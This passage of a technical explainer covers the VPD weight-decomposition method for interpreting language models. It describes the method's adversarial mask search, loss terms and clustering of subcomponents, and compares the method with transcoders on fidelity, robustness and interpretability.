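Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that VPD avoids feature splitting in principle, and they report that it uses about the same number of subcomponents when more are available. The theoretical argument holds only to the extent that training enforces the condition, and for large numbers of small parts, that enforcement depends on the adversary.

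### Combining explanations

Suppose a set of components $S_1$ explains the network's output on input $x_1$, and another set $S_2$ explains its output on $x_2$. To explain both at once, we would like to use all the components in either set:

$$f\Big(x_1 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i\in S_1\cup S_2}P_i\Big) \approx f\Big(x_1 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i\in S_1}P_i\Big),$$

and likewise for $x_2$. The strict condition guarantees this. Any components that are in $S_2$ but not in $S_1$ are unimportant on $x_1$, so we can add them without changing the output there.

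The eight-piece decomposition fails this test. For two inputs whose directions are 22.5° apart, each explanation is a different single piece. If we keep both pieces, the output on either input is almost twice as long as it should be and points in a slightly wrong direction. Each explanation is accurate by itself, but the two don't describe a common mechanism.

Bushnaq and colleagues hope to progress from describing how the network processes single inputs to describing narrow behaviours, such as closing brackets or choosing pronouns, and eventually the whole network. They say it is unclear whether their current decomposition is robust enough for this, mainly because nobody knows how much robustness is needed.

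The same concern applies to older methods that find the subnetwork behind a behaviour by learning a mask for each part of a network. Those methods use the learned masks as the ablations, so they don't check what happens when a supposedly irrelevant part is half present. Bushnaq and colleagues think such subnetworks are very unlikely to withstand an adversary. In their announcement of VPD, released as audio by LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), they extended this doubt to most methods for finding subnetworks. They had also pruned circuits of their own subcomponents without an adversary, and those circuits failed when they later applied one.

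### The remainder

SPD trained its subcomponents to add up to the original weights, but the sum was never exact. VPD puts whatever is missing into an extra part for each matrix, the Δ-component:

$$\Delta^l = W^l - \sum_c u_c^l (v_c^l)^\top.$$

The sum is now exact by definition, but a Δ-component can have any rank, so it could contain a large part of the network's computation. VPD prevents this by fixing the Δ-component's importance at 0 and including it in the ablations. The decomposed network then has to work whether the Δ-component is present, absent or partly removed. This also rules out the ninth part in the copying example. VPD further penalises the average squared size of the entries in the Δ-components.

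### Searching for the worst masks

VPD keeps SPD's formula for the masks, $m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c$. For the adversarial loss, an optimiser chooses the numbers $r_c$ to make the decomposed network's output as different as possible from the target model's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} = \max_{r}\; \frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B} D\big(f(x_b \mid W),\, f(x_b \mid W'(r))\big).$$

Here $B$ is the number of texts in a batch and $W'(r)$ denotes the masked weights. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are the same. For a language model, these are distributions over possible next tokens.

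The search uses gradient ascent. It runs the network with some choice of $r$, calculates how the divergence would change if each $r_c$ were slightly larger, and moves every $r_c$ in the direction that increases the divergence. It then resets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. In the example with the cancelling pairs, suppose the first masks give an output slightly above 1. Gradient ascent then raises the mask on every +0.1 and lowers the mask on every −0.1, which soon leads to the worst case. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always keeps a mask of 1, so the search can't ablate it.

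Restarting this search for every batch would take too much compute, so VPD keeps one set of values throughout training and updates it three times per training step. The set has a separate value for every subcomponent and Δ-component at every token position of every text in the batch, or about 1.3 billion values in the main run. When the next batch arrives, each new text starts with the most harmful values found for the text it replaces.

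With this shortcut, training might leave the adversary at a point where small steps no longer find harmful masks, even if such masks exist. The adversarial loss would then be misleadingly low. To check for this, Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate the decomposition with a new adversary that starts from scratch on each batch and takes more steps.

VPD still trains on random masks, which keep training from stalling early on and from focusing on worst cases at the expense of ordinary ones. VPD also merges SPD's two reconstruction losses into one. At each token, it draws a random number between 1 and 24 (the model has 24 decomposed matrices), masks that many matrices and leaves the others intact. One run therefore covers everything from masking a single matrix to masking the whole network.

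### A larger importance network

SPD computes importances with small networks that each receive only one subcomponent's reading. VPD replaces them with a single eight-layer transformer. For each token, the transformer receives the activations that enter all 24 matrices (27,648 numbers) and returns 38,912 importances, one for each subcomponent.

Unlike the target model, this transformer can also attend to later tokens. That is useful because what the target model computes at one token may matter only if it uses the result at a later one. Based on its published dimensions, the transformer has roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the target model.

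If the importances served directly as masks, such a large network could compute what the output should be and then select whichever parts produce it, whether or not the target model uses them that way. Bushnaq and colleagues report that this is easy in practice. When they include masks equal to the importances in the training loss, the reconstruction under those masks becomes almost perfect, but they say this wouldn't show that the decomposition had captured more of the target model's computation. They therefore use these masks only for evaluation. Christensen and Smith trained with such masks as well as random ones, so their good results under the importance masks are weaker evidence than they seem.

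Random and adversarial masks make this kind of cheating harder, because the importances then set only the range of allowed ablations.

### The frequency penalty

SPD's importance penalty does not encourage separating circuits whose sum has rank one. This seemed to affect some VPD decompositions, in which a single subcomponent would take part in two unrelated computations, one when its reading was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative.

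Bushnaq and colleagues also mention a theoretical construction called ping-pong superposition, which fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers only 21 neurons wide. Only one circuit is active at a time, and groups of eight circuits share the same source or target neurons. Each group's circuits add up to a single rank-one matrix, so eight subcomponents would satisfy the importance penalty instead of 64.

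VPD adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of times a subcomponent is important. Let $s_c$ be the sum of $|g_c|^p$ over all $N$ tokens in a batch. When $p$ is small, this is close to the number of tokens on which subcomponent $c$ has any importance. The two penalties are then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} = \frac1N\sum_c s_c, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}} = \frac1N\sum_c s_c\log_2(1+s_c).$$

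Suppose a batch uses each of eight circuits on one token, a different one for each circuit. Leaving out the factor $1/N$, the penalties are:

| | Importance penalty | Frequency penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One merged subcomponent | 8 | $8\log_2 9 \approx 25.4$ |
| Eight separate subcomponents | 8 | $8 \times \log_2 2 = 8$ |

Separating the circuits lowers only the frequency penalty. In VPD's main run, that penalty has half the weight of the importance penalty, so the separation lowers the combined penalty by about 42%.

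The difference is smaller for parts that are all used regularly. A batch in the main run contains 32,768 tokens. With the same weights, a subcomponent that is important on every token is penalized only about 1.6 times as much per use as one that is important on 1% of tokens.

The frequency penalty would also reward splitting one genuine circuit into eight copies, each important on one of the tokens where the network uses that circuit. Only the ablations prevent this kind of feature splitting, so the penalty makes it more important that they be thorough. If each copy has full strength, the remainder has to cancel seven of them, and masking exposes the mismatch. If each copy has an eighth of the strength, the network needs all eight on every token where it uses the circuit.

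Bushnaq and colleagues chose the logarithm largely because it worked in experiments, but they also give a theoretical motivation. Suppose we store a subcomponent's numbers with limited precision. A rounding error does harm on every token where the subcomponent matters, so a subcomponent that matters often has to be stored more precisely. If the harm grows with the square of the error, a subcomponent used four times as often needs one more bit per number. The number of bits then grows with the logarithm of the frequency, and the total over all uses grows roughly as frequency times its logarithm. The derivation makes the strong simplifying assumption that a rounding error of a given size does about the same harm for every subcomponent. The researchers say they aren't confident that this penalty, or any of their other losses, is the best choice.

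### The training objective

VPD's full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} + \beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{stochastic}} + \beta_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} + \beta_4\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}} + \beta_5\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}.$$

| Loss | What it penalises | Weight in the main run |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Changes to the output under the adversary's masks | 0.5 |
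| Stochastic | Changes to the output under random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance | The number of subcomponents needed per token | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | Subcomponents that are important on many tokens | 0.0001 |
| Δ | The size of the remainder | 10,000,000 |

The last weight looks extreme because the loss it multiplies is an average over about 28 million small numbers. That loss ended at 0.0000024, but after weighting it still made up about 24 of the final total of 24.6. The total is therefore a poor measure of the decomposition's quality.

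Training begins with 400 steps that only fit the subcomponents to the weights. The main run then takes 400,000 steps on batches of 64 texts with 512 tokens each, or about 13 billion tokens. This is a quarter as many as the target model was trained on, but each step runs the masked model several times and also runs the large importance network. The exponent $p$ starts at 2, where optimisation is easier, and falls steadily to 0.4 during the run.

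Bushnaq and colleagues recommend that anyone decomposing another model track the reconstruction error under a new adversary and the average number of important subcomponents per token. That number should be well below the rank of the matrices, since otherwise the decomposition hasn't simplified anything. They warn against relying on the error under masks equal to the importances, for the reason given above.

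Most of the tuning concerns the weight on the importance penalty and the learning rates of the decomposition and the adversary. The importance penalty can be too strong or too weak, as in SPD. If the frequency penalty is too weak, the decomposition has fewer subcomponents, and each does several things. The two penalties also interact, so raising one may require lowering the other.

The number of subcomponents matters less, as long as there are enough. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest providing up to about twice as many as the model turns out to need, but their own run provided almost four times as many as it used.

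VPD remains sensitive to its settings, as APD and SPD were, but researchers can now judge those settings without knowing the right answer in advance. They still have to decide how much reconstruction error to accept in exchange for fewer active subcomponents, and neither measurement determines how much is acceptable.

### How much robustness is enough?

If a decomposition isn't robust enough, explanations of single inputs don't combine. But requiring full robustness would exclude descriptions most researchers would want to accept. Bushnaq and colleagues show this with networks that contain more circuits than neurons. On any input most circuits are inactive, but each still adds a little interference to the neurons it shares with others. These small contributions mostly cancel, so we would like to call the inactive circuits unimportant. But an adversary can remove all the inactive circuits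 whose interference is negative and keep the rest, so that the remaining interference adds up and changes the output.

Real circuits can produce the same arithmetic as the cancelling pairs. Suppose 200 circuits that are inactive on an input each add +0.1 or −0.1 to a value, with 100 of each sign. Random masks give a mean squared error of about 0.17, and the worst masks give a squared error of 100. The model uses these circuits on other inputs, but full robustness would require marking all 200 as important on this one, which hardly depends on them.

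The difference between the two cases appears only when we apply the same masks to several inputs. With the invented pairs, keeping every +0.1 and removing every −0.1 multiplies the output by 11 on any input. With the real circuits, the signs of the interference vary between inputs, so masks that cause a large error on one input cause little on most others. If the signs are random, no fixed choice of masks can raise the mean squared error over many inputs above about 0.5.

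Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the new adversary in their evaluations use the same masks for all the texts in a batch. It can still exploit systematic flaws but can't tune its masks to the noise on a single text. Ideally they would share masks across the whole dataset, but that would take too much compute. In training, each place in the batch has its own masks, which are discouraged from fitting a particular text only because the texts keep changing. This seems a weaker safeguard than sharing masks, and training might mark some inactive circuits as important because of their interference.

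Even with shared masks, it is unclear how long the adversary should search. The decomposed language model withstands about 20 steps of a new adversary reasonably well but fails completely by 160. Bushnaq and colleagues have no fully satisfying answer, but they suggest asking which ablations people will want to make. For instance, someone might want to remove a model's knowledge of biology by masking subcomponents that matter only in biology texts. The edited model should behave as before on all other texts. These masks would be very unlikely to happen to be tuned to the noise on some unrelated text, and even then only that text would be affected. A systematic flaw in the decomposition, however, could spoil the edit on many texts.

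They add that in the toy case the inactive circuits do contribute slightly to the output. A description that omits them is therefore mostly faithful rather than completely faithful, but they think the loss of faithfulness is usually worth it because the description is much shorter.

This is a reasonable standard for editing a model. It is less satisfying as a test of whether the parts are the network's mechanisms, because the answer shouldn't depend on which edits anyone plans to make. It also doesn't yet specify how much error to accept after a given number of steps.

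Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a better adversary might concentrate on sums of the subcomponents that are important on other texts in the same batch. This would be a more specific test, because those combinations matter for joining explanations. They call their current search relatively primitive and expect that much greater robustness is achievable.

The current test may be stricter than necessary in one respect. VPD masks every rank-one subcomponent separately, so if two belong to the same mechanism, the adversary can remove one and keep the other, even though the definition only requires that the whole mechanism be removable. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether this causes substantial problems in practice. Avoiding it would require knowing during training which subcomponents belong together, but VPD groups them only after training.

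## How are parts of single matrices grouped into whole mechanisms?

SPD and VPD split individual weight matrices into rank-one pieces, but a mechanism can have a higher rank, like the identity matrix in the toy models, or use several layers. To recover whole mechanisms, we have to decide which pieces belong together and add them up.

The SPD paper needed no explicit method for grouping subcomponents into mechanisms, because Bushnaq and colleagues knew what each toy model computed. Nobody knows this for a language model, so the VPD paper adds a clustering algorithm that runs after training and puts every subcomponent into exactly one group.

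### The cost of a grouping

The algorithm looks only at when subcomponents are causally important, not at what they read or write. It rounds every importance above 0.01 up to 1 and the rest down to 0. A group counts as important at a token if at least one of its members does. Based on the minimum description length principle, Bushnaq and colleagues then give each grouping a cost:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MDL}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\,(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i),$$

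where $k$ is the number of groups, $s_i$ is the number of tokens at which group $i$ is important, and $r_i$ is the number of subcomponents in it.

This has the same form as the description length in the APD paper, but the explanation is new and involves two readers. The first reader receives descriptions of a whole dataset, along with a full list of the groups, and then needs only $\log_2 k$ bits to identify each group in use. The formula leaves out the bits for the list, which is sent only once. The second reader receives a description of one token and has no list, so the description has to contain the subcomponents themselves. The number $\alpha$ sets how much weight the second reader's description length gets.

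Here is a small example with four subcomponents, A, B, C and D, and $\alpha = 2$. A and B are important at the same four tokens and nowhere else. C and D are each important at four other tokens, only one of which they share.

| Grouping | Cost |
|---|---|
| A, B, C and D separate | 64.0 |
| A with B | 51.0 |
| C with D | 67.8 |
| A with B, and C with D | 55.0 |
| All four together | 88.0 |

Joining A and B and leaving the other two alone gives the shortest total description. The second reader's description gets no longer, since that reader needs both subcomponents at those four tokens anyway. The first reader needs one fewer name at each of those tokens, and the names become slightly shorter because there are fewer groups. Two subcomponents that are always important together therefore take less description as one group, whatever the value of $\alpha$.

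Joining C and D means sending the second reader both subcomponents at seven tokens, although six of those tokens need only one. With $\alpha = 1$, this would matter less, and if A and B were already joined, also joining C and D would lower the cost from 35.0 to 33.0.

### Merging step by step

With about 10,000 subcomponents in use, nobody can check every possible grouping. The algorithm starts with each subcomponent in its own group and merges two groups at a time. Merging groups $i$ and $j$ changes the cost by

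$$(s_\Sigma - s_i - s_j)\log_2\frac{k-1}{k} + s_{i\cup j}\log_2(k-1) - (s_i+s_j)\log_2 k + \alpha\big(s_{i\cup j}(r_i+r_j) - s_i r_i - s_j r_j\big),$$

where $s_\Sigma$ is the sum of all the $s_i$ and $s_{i\cup j}$ counts the tokens at which either group is important. The first term is the saving from shorter names for all the other groups. The next two terms give the change in the cost of naming the merged pair, and the last term gives the change for the second reader. (The paper writes $s_{i\cup j}$ with a symbol that it defines as the number of tokens at which *both* groups are important, but its rule for choosing $\alpha$ follows only if the symbol means "either" here.)

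The algorithm ranks all the pairs by cost and picks one to merge at random, with a probability proportional to $e^{-0.2J}$ for the pair at rank $J$, counting from zero. It picks the best pair about 18% of the time and one of the best five about 63% of the time. Always merging the lowest-cost pair could lead to a poor grouping, because an early merge can rule out better ones later. The algorithm keeps merging until only one group remains, then returns the groups from the step where further merging stopped lowering the cost.

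### Choosing α

Suppose two subcomponents are important equally often, and let $q$ be the share of one's tokens at which the other is important too. If there are many groups, merging the two lowers the cost when

$$\alpha < \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2}.$$

With 10,000 groups and $\alpha = 1$, two such subcomponents would merge if they shared more than 13% of their tokens. The threshold rises to 60% with $\alpha = 10$ and to 88% with $\alpha = 50$.

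In practice, $\alpha$ expresses how much we prefer short explanations of single tokens to explanations that reuse the same groups across a dataset. If we took the story of the two readers literally and gave both readers equal weight, $\alpha$ would be the number of bits in a subcomponent. A subcomponent of one of the language model's attention matrices has 1,536 numbers, or 24,576 bits at 16 bits each, so two of them would have to share more than 99.97% of their tokens to merge, and almost none would. Bushnaq and colleagues say they didn't tune $\alpha$ particularly carefully, so the components they report may not be the best possible grouping.

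### What the counts leave out

The algorithm counts two subcomponents as important together only if they are important at the same token position. This is a serious limitation for attention, which matches a query at one token with a key at another. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of an induction head, whose query and key subcomponents might never be important at the same position. In the toy induction head described earlier, the second-layer query matters at the final token and the key matters at the token to be copied. The two belong to one mechanism, but the counts provide no basis for grouping them.

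The query and key subcomponents behind the language model's attention to previous tokens are important at almost every token, so the algorithm would group them together for any moderate $\alpha$. But it would also group them with any other subcomponents that are almost always important, whether or not they interact. The same query subcomponent also works with a second key subcomponent, important at 16% of tokens, to attend to punctuation and other boundaries in the text. The algorithm can't represent both pairings because it allows each subcomponent only one group.

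Grouping only after training also makes VPD's ablation test stricter than necessary, because subcomponents of the same mechanism have separate masks. In the six-weight network with all three inputs on, for example, removing only one column changes the output, but if all three columns shared a mask, the output would stay at zero for every value of the mask. The clustering algorithm would still count the group as important because each column is important, a rule Bushnaq and colleagues call somewhat conservative. They suggest that future methods could cluster during training and use the groups to choose the masks if the extra strictness causes problems.

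*Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* proposes a different algorithm for SPD. It links subcomponents by the correlation between their importances, then uses spectral clustering to divide the resulting network into tightly connected groups. According to its abstract, the method recovered the known circuits of synthetic models. In small language models, it found groups spanning several layers that seemed to track important entities or verb tense. The abstract presents these groups as hypotheses for later causal tests.

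Unlike description length, correlation doesn't join unrelated subcomponents just because both are often important. But it can fail for mechanisms that every input needs, such as the identity matrix, because the correlation between two importances is undefined if both are always exactly 1.

### Grouping by effect instead of timing

Both algorithms rely on co-activation, which here means that subcomponents are important at the same time. An alternative is to group subcomponents that have similar effects on the output. William Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* compares the two approaches in a self-published experiment that has not been peer reviewed.

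Mayner's main alternative uses Fisher information, which measures how much a network's output distribution changes when its parameters change slightly. Two subcomponents count as similar if small changes to them push the output in similar directions. Another is K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), an approximation to Fisher information that also uses the activations entering each matrix. Other researchers use such curvature measures to split weights directly. Before running the experiment, Mayner predicted that Fisher similarity would recover known mechanisms better than co-activation and at least as well as K-FAC.

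The test used 20 published decompositions of residual-MLP toy models, 15 made with SPD and 5 with VPD. Mayner scored each grouping with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match with the known mechanisms and about 0 for a random grouping.

| Similarity measure | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Co-activation, importances not rounded | 0.992 |
| Co-activation, rounded at 0.1 | 0.976 |
| Co-activation, rounded at 0.01 | 0.761 |
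| K-FAC | 0.248 |
| Fisher | −0.012 |

Fisher did no better than shuffled data, so the prediction clearly failed. The third row is relevant to VPD, whose clustering algorithm rounds at 0.01 by default. It suggests that this threshold may be too low, but the uncertainty is large, and the interval for the difference from unrounded importances just reaches zero.

These toy models are close to ideal for grouping by co-activation because each known mechanism corresponds to a single input feature and few features are on at once. Subcomponents that serve the same feature are therefore needed on the same inputs. But in a language model, different mechanisms may often run at the same token. The scores in the table also apply only when the algorithm already has the right number of groups, so they don't help with choosing $\alpha$.

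Fisher did better on 27 artificial decompositions with planted groups, scoring 0.36 while co-activation scored at chance. But the importances in that test contained no useful information about which subcomponents belonged together, so Mayner treats the result as a diagnostic for one set-up rather than evidence that Fisher works whenever co-activation fails.

### Testing groups in the language model

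Mayner also tried the measures on VPD's 67-million-parameter model. The original plan was to choose settings on some documents and test on others, but the dataset didn't record which document each text came from. Mayner split the data by sequence instead, and fixed the new protocol before computing any test results. Mayner also changed the question to whether K-FAC or another gradient-based measure, called tangent-field, could beat co-activation.

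Mayner had no known mechanisms to compare the groups against, and so measured how well each set of groups compressed the model. The score is the area under a curve showing how far the next-token predictions diverge from the intact model's as the total rank of the groups in use varies, so smaller is better. With 1,024 groups, K-FAC's area was 0.011 larger than co-activation's, and tangent-field's was 0.013 larger than co-activation's. These gaps are large, since the average area for the three measures on the validation texts was only 0.008. Even a control measure that ignored the direction of a subcomponent's effect did better than K-FAC and tangent-field, though worse than co-activation.

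Two further tests covered closing brackets and choosing possessive pronouns. One prompt was "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", with "her" as the target. Removing the co-activation groups selected for this behaviour lowered the log-probability of "her" by 14.2, compared with 1.8 for K-FAC's groups. Keeping only the selected co-activation groups restored nearly all of the target's log-probability, while keeping only K-FAC's selected groups restored almost none.

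Mayner counts this in favour of co-activation, but it may only mean that the co-activation groups contained more of the model. A drop of 14.2 makes "her" less likely than a uniform guess among the model's 50,277 tokens, which is far more damage than we would expect from losing information about the businesswoman's gender. These groups also disrupted unrelated text more. The compression test is better evidence because it compares the measures over the same range of ranks.

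The experiment supports co-activation over the alternatives Mayner tried. We should treat this result as preliminary, because the experiment has a single author and the write-up wrongly expands VPD as "variational parameter decomposition".

### Why the VPD analysis rarely used groups

Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used their clustering algorithm, because they found that single subcomponents were usually interpretable without it. Most of their findings therefore don't depend on the choice of $\alpha$. But the algorithm remains largely untested on the problem it was meant for, and it is unclear whether most of the pieces they interpret are whole mechanisms.

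A subcomponent can be interpretable without being a complete mechanism. If a mechanism consists of two subcomponents that are always important together, each will look meaningful by itself, because both are important on the same coherent set of examples. To study attention, Bushnaq and colleagues pair query and key subcomponents by how strongly their weights interact, which is information the clustering algorithm doesn't use.

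Bushnaq and colleagues report one comparison between single and grouped parts. They repeated the decomposition from different random starting points and matched each part with its most similar counterpart in another run. If the runs had found the same mechanisms but split them differently, grouping should have made the results much more alike. The average cosine similarity rose only from 0.28 for single subcomponents to 0.32 for groups. The clustering may be poor, or the runs may have found different mechanisms. They think it quite possible that a network has many equally good decompositions, in which case better clustering alone wouldn't make the results match.

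## How does a decomposed language model compare with sparse dictionary methods?

Researchers can check a toy model's decomposition against known mechanisms, but for a language model they need indirect measures, such as how well a few parts reproduce the model's predictions and whether those parts respond to recognisable kinds of text. Bushnaq and colleagues took such measurements for VPD, per-layer transcoders and cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can also write to later layers. Their only comparison with sparse autoencoders uses one published figure for GPT-4.

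### The decomposed model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained the target model on an uncopyrighted subset of the Pile, a large public collection of text and code. The model is an ordinary four-layer transformer that reads up to 512 tokens at a time and predicts each next token from a vocabulary of 50,277. About 39 million of its 67 million weights belong to the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors and vectors back into predictions. VPD splits only the other 28 million weights, which form four attention matrices and two MLP matrices in each layer.

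VPD had 38,912 subcomponents available for these 24 matrices. At the end of training, 9,972 were alive, meaning that their importance averaged more than one in a million, and 205 had an importance above zero at a typical token. 205 subcomponents amount to between 1% and 3% of the decomposed weights, depending on how many of them lie in MLP matrices. The first layer has 3,709 alive subcomponents and uses about 45 at a typical token, the second has 848 and uses about 19, and the last has 3,472 and uses 92.

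The alive subcomponents probably can't add up to the original weights on their own. Each of the 24 matrices can have a rank of up to 768, for a total of 18,432, and trained matrices usually come close to full rank. The 9,972 alive subcomponents have rank one each, so together they fall well short of that total. Since the Δ-components are tiny, the dead subcomponents must hold most of the missing weights, which the decomposition treats as unnecessary on practically every token. VPD therefore uses fewer parts per matrix, on average, than singular value decomposition would give. Having more parts than the rank was supposed to help with superposition, but the average matrix doesn't have that many, though some individual matrices may.

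### Fidelity

The simplest test is to run the model with some of its subcomponents masked and measure how much worse it predicts text. The measure used is cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token. A loss of 2.71 corresponds to a typical probability of 6.7%, and a loss of 3.02 to 4.9%. All the masked runs in this table leave out the Δ-components.

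| Subcomponents used | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None masked | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| All, with importances as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |
| *Original model, for comparison* | 2.71 | 100% |

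The first row shows that the subcomponents add up to very nearly the original weights. Random masks do better than removing every unimportant subcomponent because they leave about half of each one in place. The unimportant subcomponents therefore contribute to the predictions, and the model loses 0.23 when all of them are removed. Explaining a prediction with only the 205 important subcomponents means accepting that loss.

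"Pretraining compute recovered" is the share of the original training run that the target model needed to first reach a given loss. That run had 100,000 steps, so with only the important subcomponents, the decomposed model predicts about as well as the target model did at step 11,800. Loss falls quickly early in training and very slowly later, so the measure is more sensitive at low losses. A rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.72 lowers the measure by almost 18 percentage points, while a rise from 2.94 to 3.02 lowers it by less than four.

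This makes comparisons between models risky. The only other figure Bushnaq and colleagues could find is the 10% for GPT-4 with an autoencoder in one layer. VPD's 8% to 27% for a whole model compares well with that, but they warn that this assumes both models used their training compute about equally efficiently.

The 67-million-parameter model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, or almost 800 per weight. A common rule of thumb for efficient training is about 20. Late in a run this long, the loss hardly falls, so even a small rise in loss corresponds to a large share of the compute, which makes VPD look worse. But the learning rate was still high early in the run, so a model that finished its training with a tenth of the compute would probably do better than this one did at step 10,000. In that respect, the measure makes VPD look better. It is hard to say which effect is larger, or how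 either compares with the same effects in GPT-4.

Bushnaq and colleagues say that good reconstruction is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful decomposition. They also want to avoid a single cut-off between important and unimportant parts. A future importance network could predict the level of detail at which each subcomponent starts to matter. The same decomposition would then give either a short, rough account of a prediction or a longer, more accurate one.

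### Robustness

The masks in the table are all either random or fixed by the importances. The next test uses a new adversary, with shared masks, on a batch of 128 texts. The divergence from the target model's predictions grows quickly with the length of the search:

| Adversary's steps | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.83 | 1.35 | 3.84 | 25.3 | 40.2 |

For comparison, random masks on a random selection of the matrices give a divergence of about 0.24. The version of the paper on the website of Goodfire adds that setting all the target model's weight matrices to zero gives about 67.2. A uniform guess among all 50,277 tokens would score at most 10.8, if the divergence is measured from the target model's distribution, as is usual. By 160 steps, then, the masked model is much worse than one that has learned nothing. (Zeroing the matrices is worse still,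 presumably because the embeddings that remain produce confident but wrong predictions.)

After 20 steps the damage is moderate. Bushnaq and colleagues had the model write text under those masks and were surprised that the text wasn't complete nonsense. But the adversary can only weaken subcomponents that VPD has marked as at least partly unnecessary, so the failure at 320 steps means many of those markings are wrong when taken together.

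Even with shared masks, the adversary fits about 39,000 mask values to only 65,536 tokens, so some of the damage may be specific to that batch. Applying the same masks to new texts would show how much of the damage is systematic. We can't use robustness to rank VPD against the transcoders, because there are no corresponding figures for them.

### Sparsity and loss

Bushnaq and colleagues next replaced all four MLP layers at once, either with transcoders or with the important subcomponents of the MLP matrices, and measured how much the loss rose. They trained transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents, with 8 to 64 active per token. Like APD, the transcoders used batch top-k to choose their active parts.

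A method that may use more parts should have a lower loss, so the comparison has to hold the number of parts fixed. Unfortunately, a transcoder latent and a subcomponent are different kinds of part. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore counted in three ways:

- **Active parts per module.** This compares the latents active in one transcoder with the subcomponents active in one weight matrix. It favours VPD, which needs two matrices for each MLP layer.
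- **Active parts per MLP output.** This adds up the subcomponents in both matrices. It also counts a cross-layer latent once for every layer it writes to. If 16 latents are active in each layer, the output of the fourth MLP layer can draw on 64.
- **Active weights.** A per-layer latent has one vector to read with and one to write with, or 1,536 numbers in this model. An MLP subcomponent has 3,840. A cross-layer latent in the first layer also has 3,840, since it needs four vectors to write with.

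For the same amount of activity, VPD increased the loss less than both kinds of transcoder, whichever way Bushnaq and colleagues counted that activity. But the result does depend on what each method was trained to do. The transcoders were trained to reproduce the output of each MLP layer, while VPD was trained to reproduce the model's final predictions, which is much closer to what the test measures. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this is arguably unfair to the transcoders.

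Other differences also favour VPD. Each transcoder was trained on 500 million tokens, while VPD's main run used 26 times as many. All the transcoders had the same learning rate, whereas VPD's learning rates usually need extensive tuning. A transcoder selects its active latents with a single matrix multiplication on the current token's activations, while VPD selects its active subcomponents with an importance network larger than the target model. Some of VPD's advantage may therefore come from better selection rather than better parts. Giving a transcoder an equally powerful network to choose its latents could test this.

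### The same objective for both

To make the comparison fairer, Bushnaq and colleagues trained new transcoders to reproduce the model's final predictions. In clean-input mode, each transcoder receives the original model's activations at that layer. In error-propagating mode, it receives the activations that result from the earlier transcoders, including their errors. They also trained some per-layer transcoders one at a time, leaving the other three MLP layers intact.

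The choice made a large difference because the transcoders imitated their MLP layers imperfectly and so had errors to pass on. The table gives the rise in loss for per-layer transcoders and for VPD.

| Method | Tested as trained | Tested in another mode |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders, clean-input | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 (error-propagating) |
| Transcoders, error-propagating | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 (clean-input) |
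| Transcoders, one at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 (all four together) |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

VPD no longer has a clear lead. It does about as well as the best error-propagating transcoders in the mode they were trained for, and the transcoders trained for the other two modes beat it in theirs. With 16 active latents per layer, for example, clean-input transcoders raise the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But all these transcoders, as well as cross-layer transcoders, do much worse in a mode they weren't trained for, while VPD's results stay in the same range.

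Bushnaq and colleagues think these transcoders learn to compensate for one another's errors rather than imitate their own layers. That seems likely. In clean-input mode, for instance, the last transcoder still receives everything the original first three layers computed, so it can supply information that the earlier transcoders lost. When it receives their output instead, that information is missing. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore see VPD's stability as an advantage and its somewhat higher loss as an expected result of its faithfulness.

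They attribute the stability partly to VPD's parts being pieces of the original weights. They also note that VPD's training masks random selections of matrices by random amounts, which covers situations like all three test modes. Each transcoder was trained in only one mode. A transcoder trained on a random mixture of the three might also be stable, and comparing it with VPD would help separate the benefit of decomposing weights from that of varied training.

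The figures for VPD are also puzzling. Keeping only the important subcomponents in all 24 matrices raised the loss by 0.23, but doing so in the MLP matrices alone raised it by 0.32 or more. The two tests probably differ in some other respect, so it is safer not to combine their numbers.

### Coherence

A part is easier to interpret if the inputs that activate it have something in common. For a subcomponent, "activate" can refer to either its causal importance or its activation. The activation, $\lVert u\rVert\,(v^\top x)$, measures how strongly the subcomponent responds to the vector entering the matrix, whether or not this response affects the final output. Because of superposition, a subcomponent often responds to vectors on which it isn't needed.

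Bushnaq and colleagues found that subcomponents tend to activate on coherent kinds of text. For example, one value subcomponent in the second layer responds to conjunctions such as "and", "or" and "but". To compare VPD with transcoders more systematically, they used intruder detection. They gave a language model several examples that activate a part and one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. The task is easier when the activating examples clearly belong together. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

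For VPD, the importances determined which examples counted. Ignoring importances below 0.1 improved the scores drastically. With this threshold, subcomponents scored about as well as the latents of transcoders trained layer by layer, as is standard, and better than those of transcoders trained on the final output.

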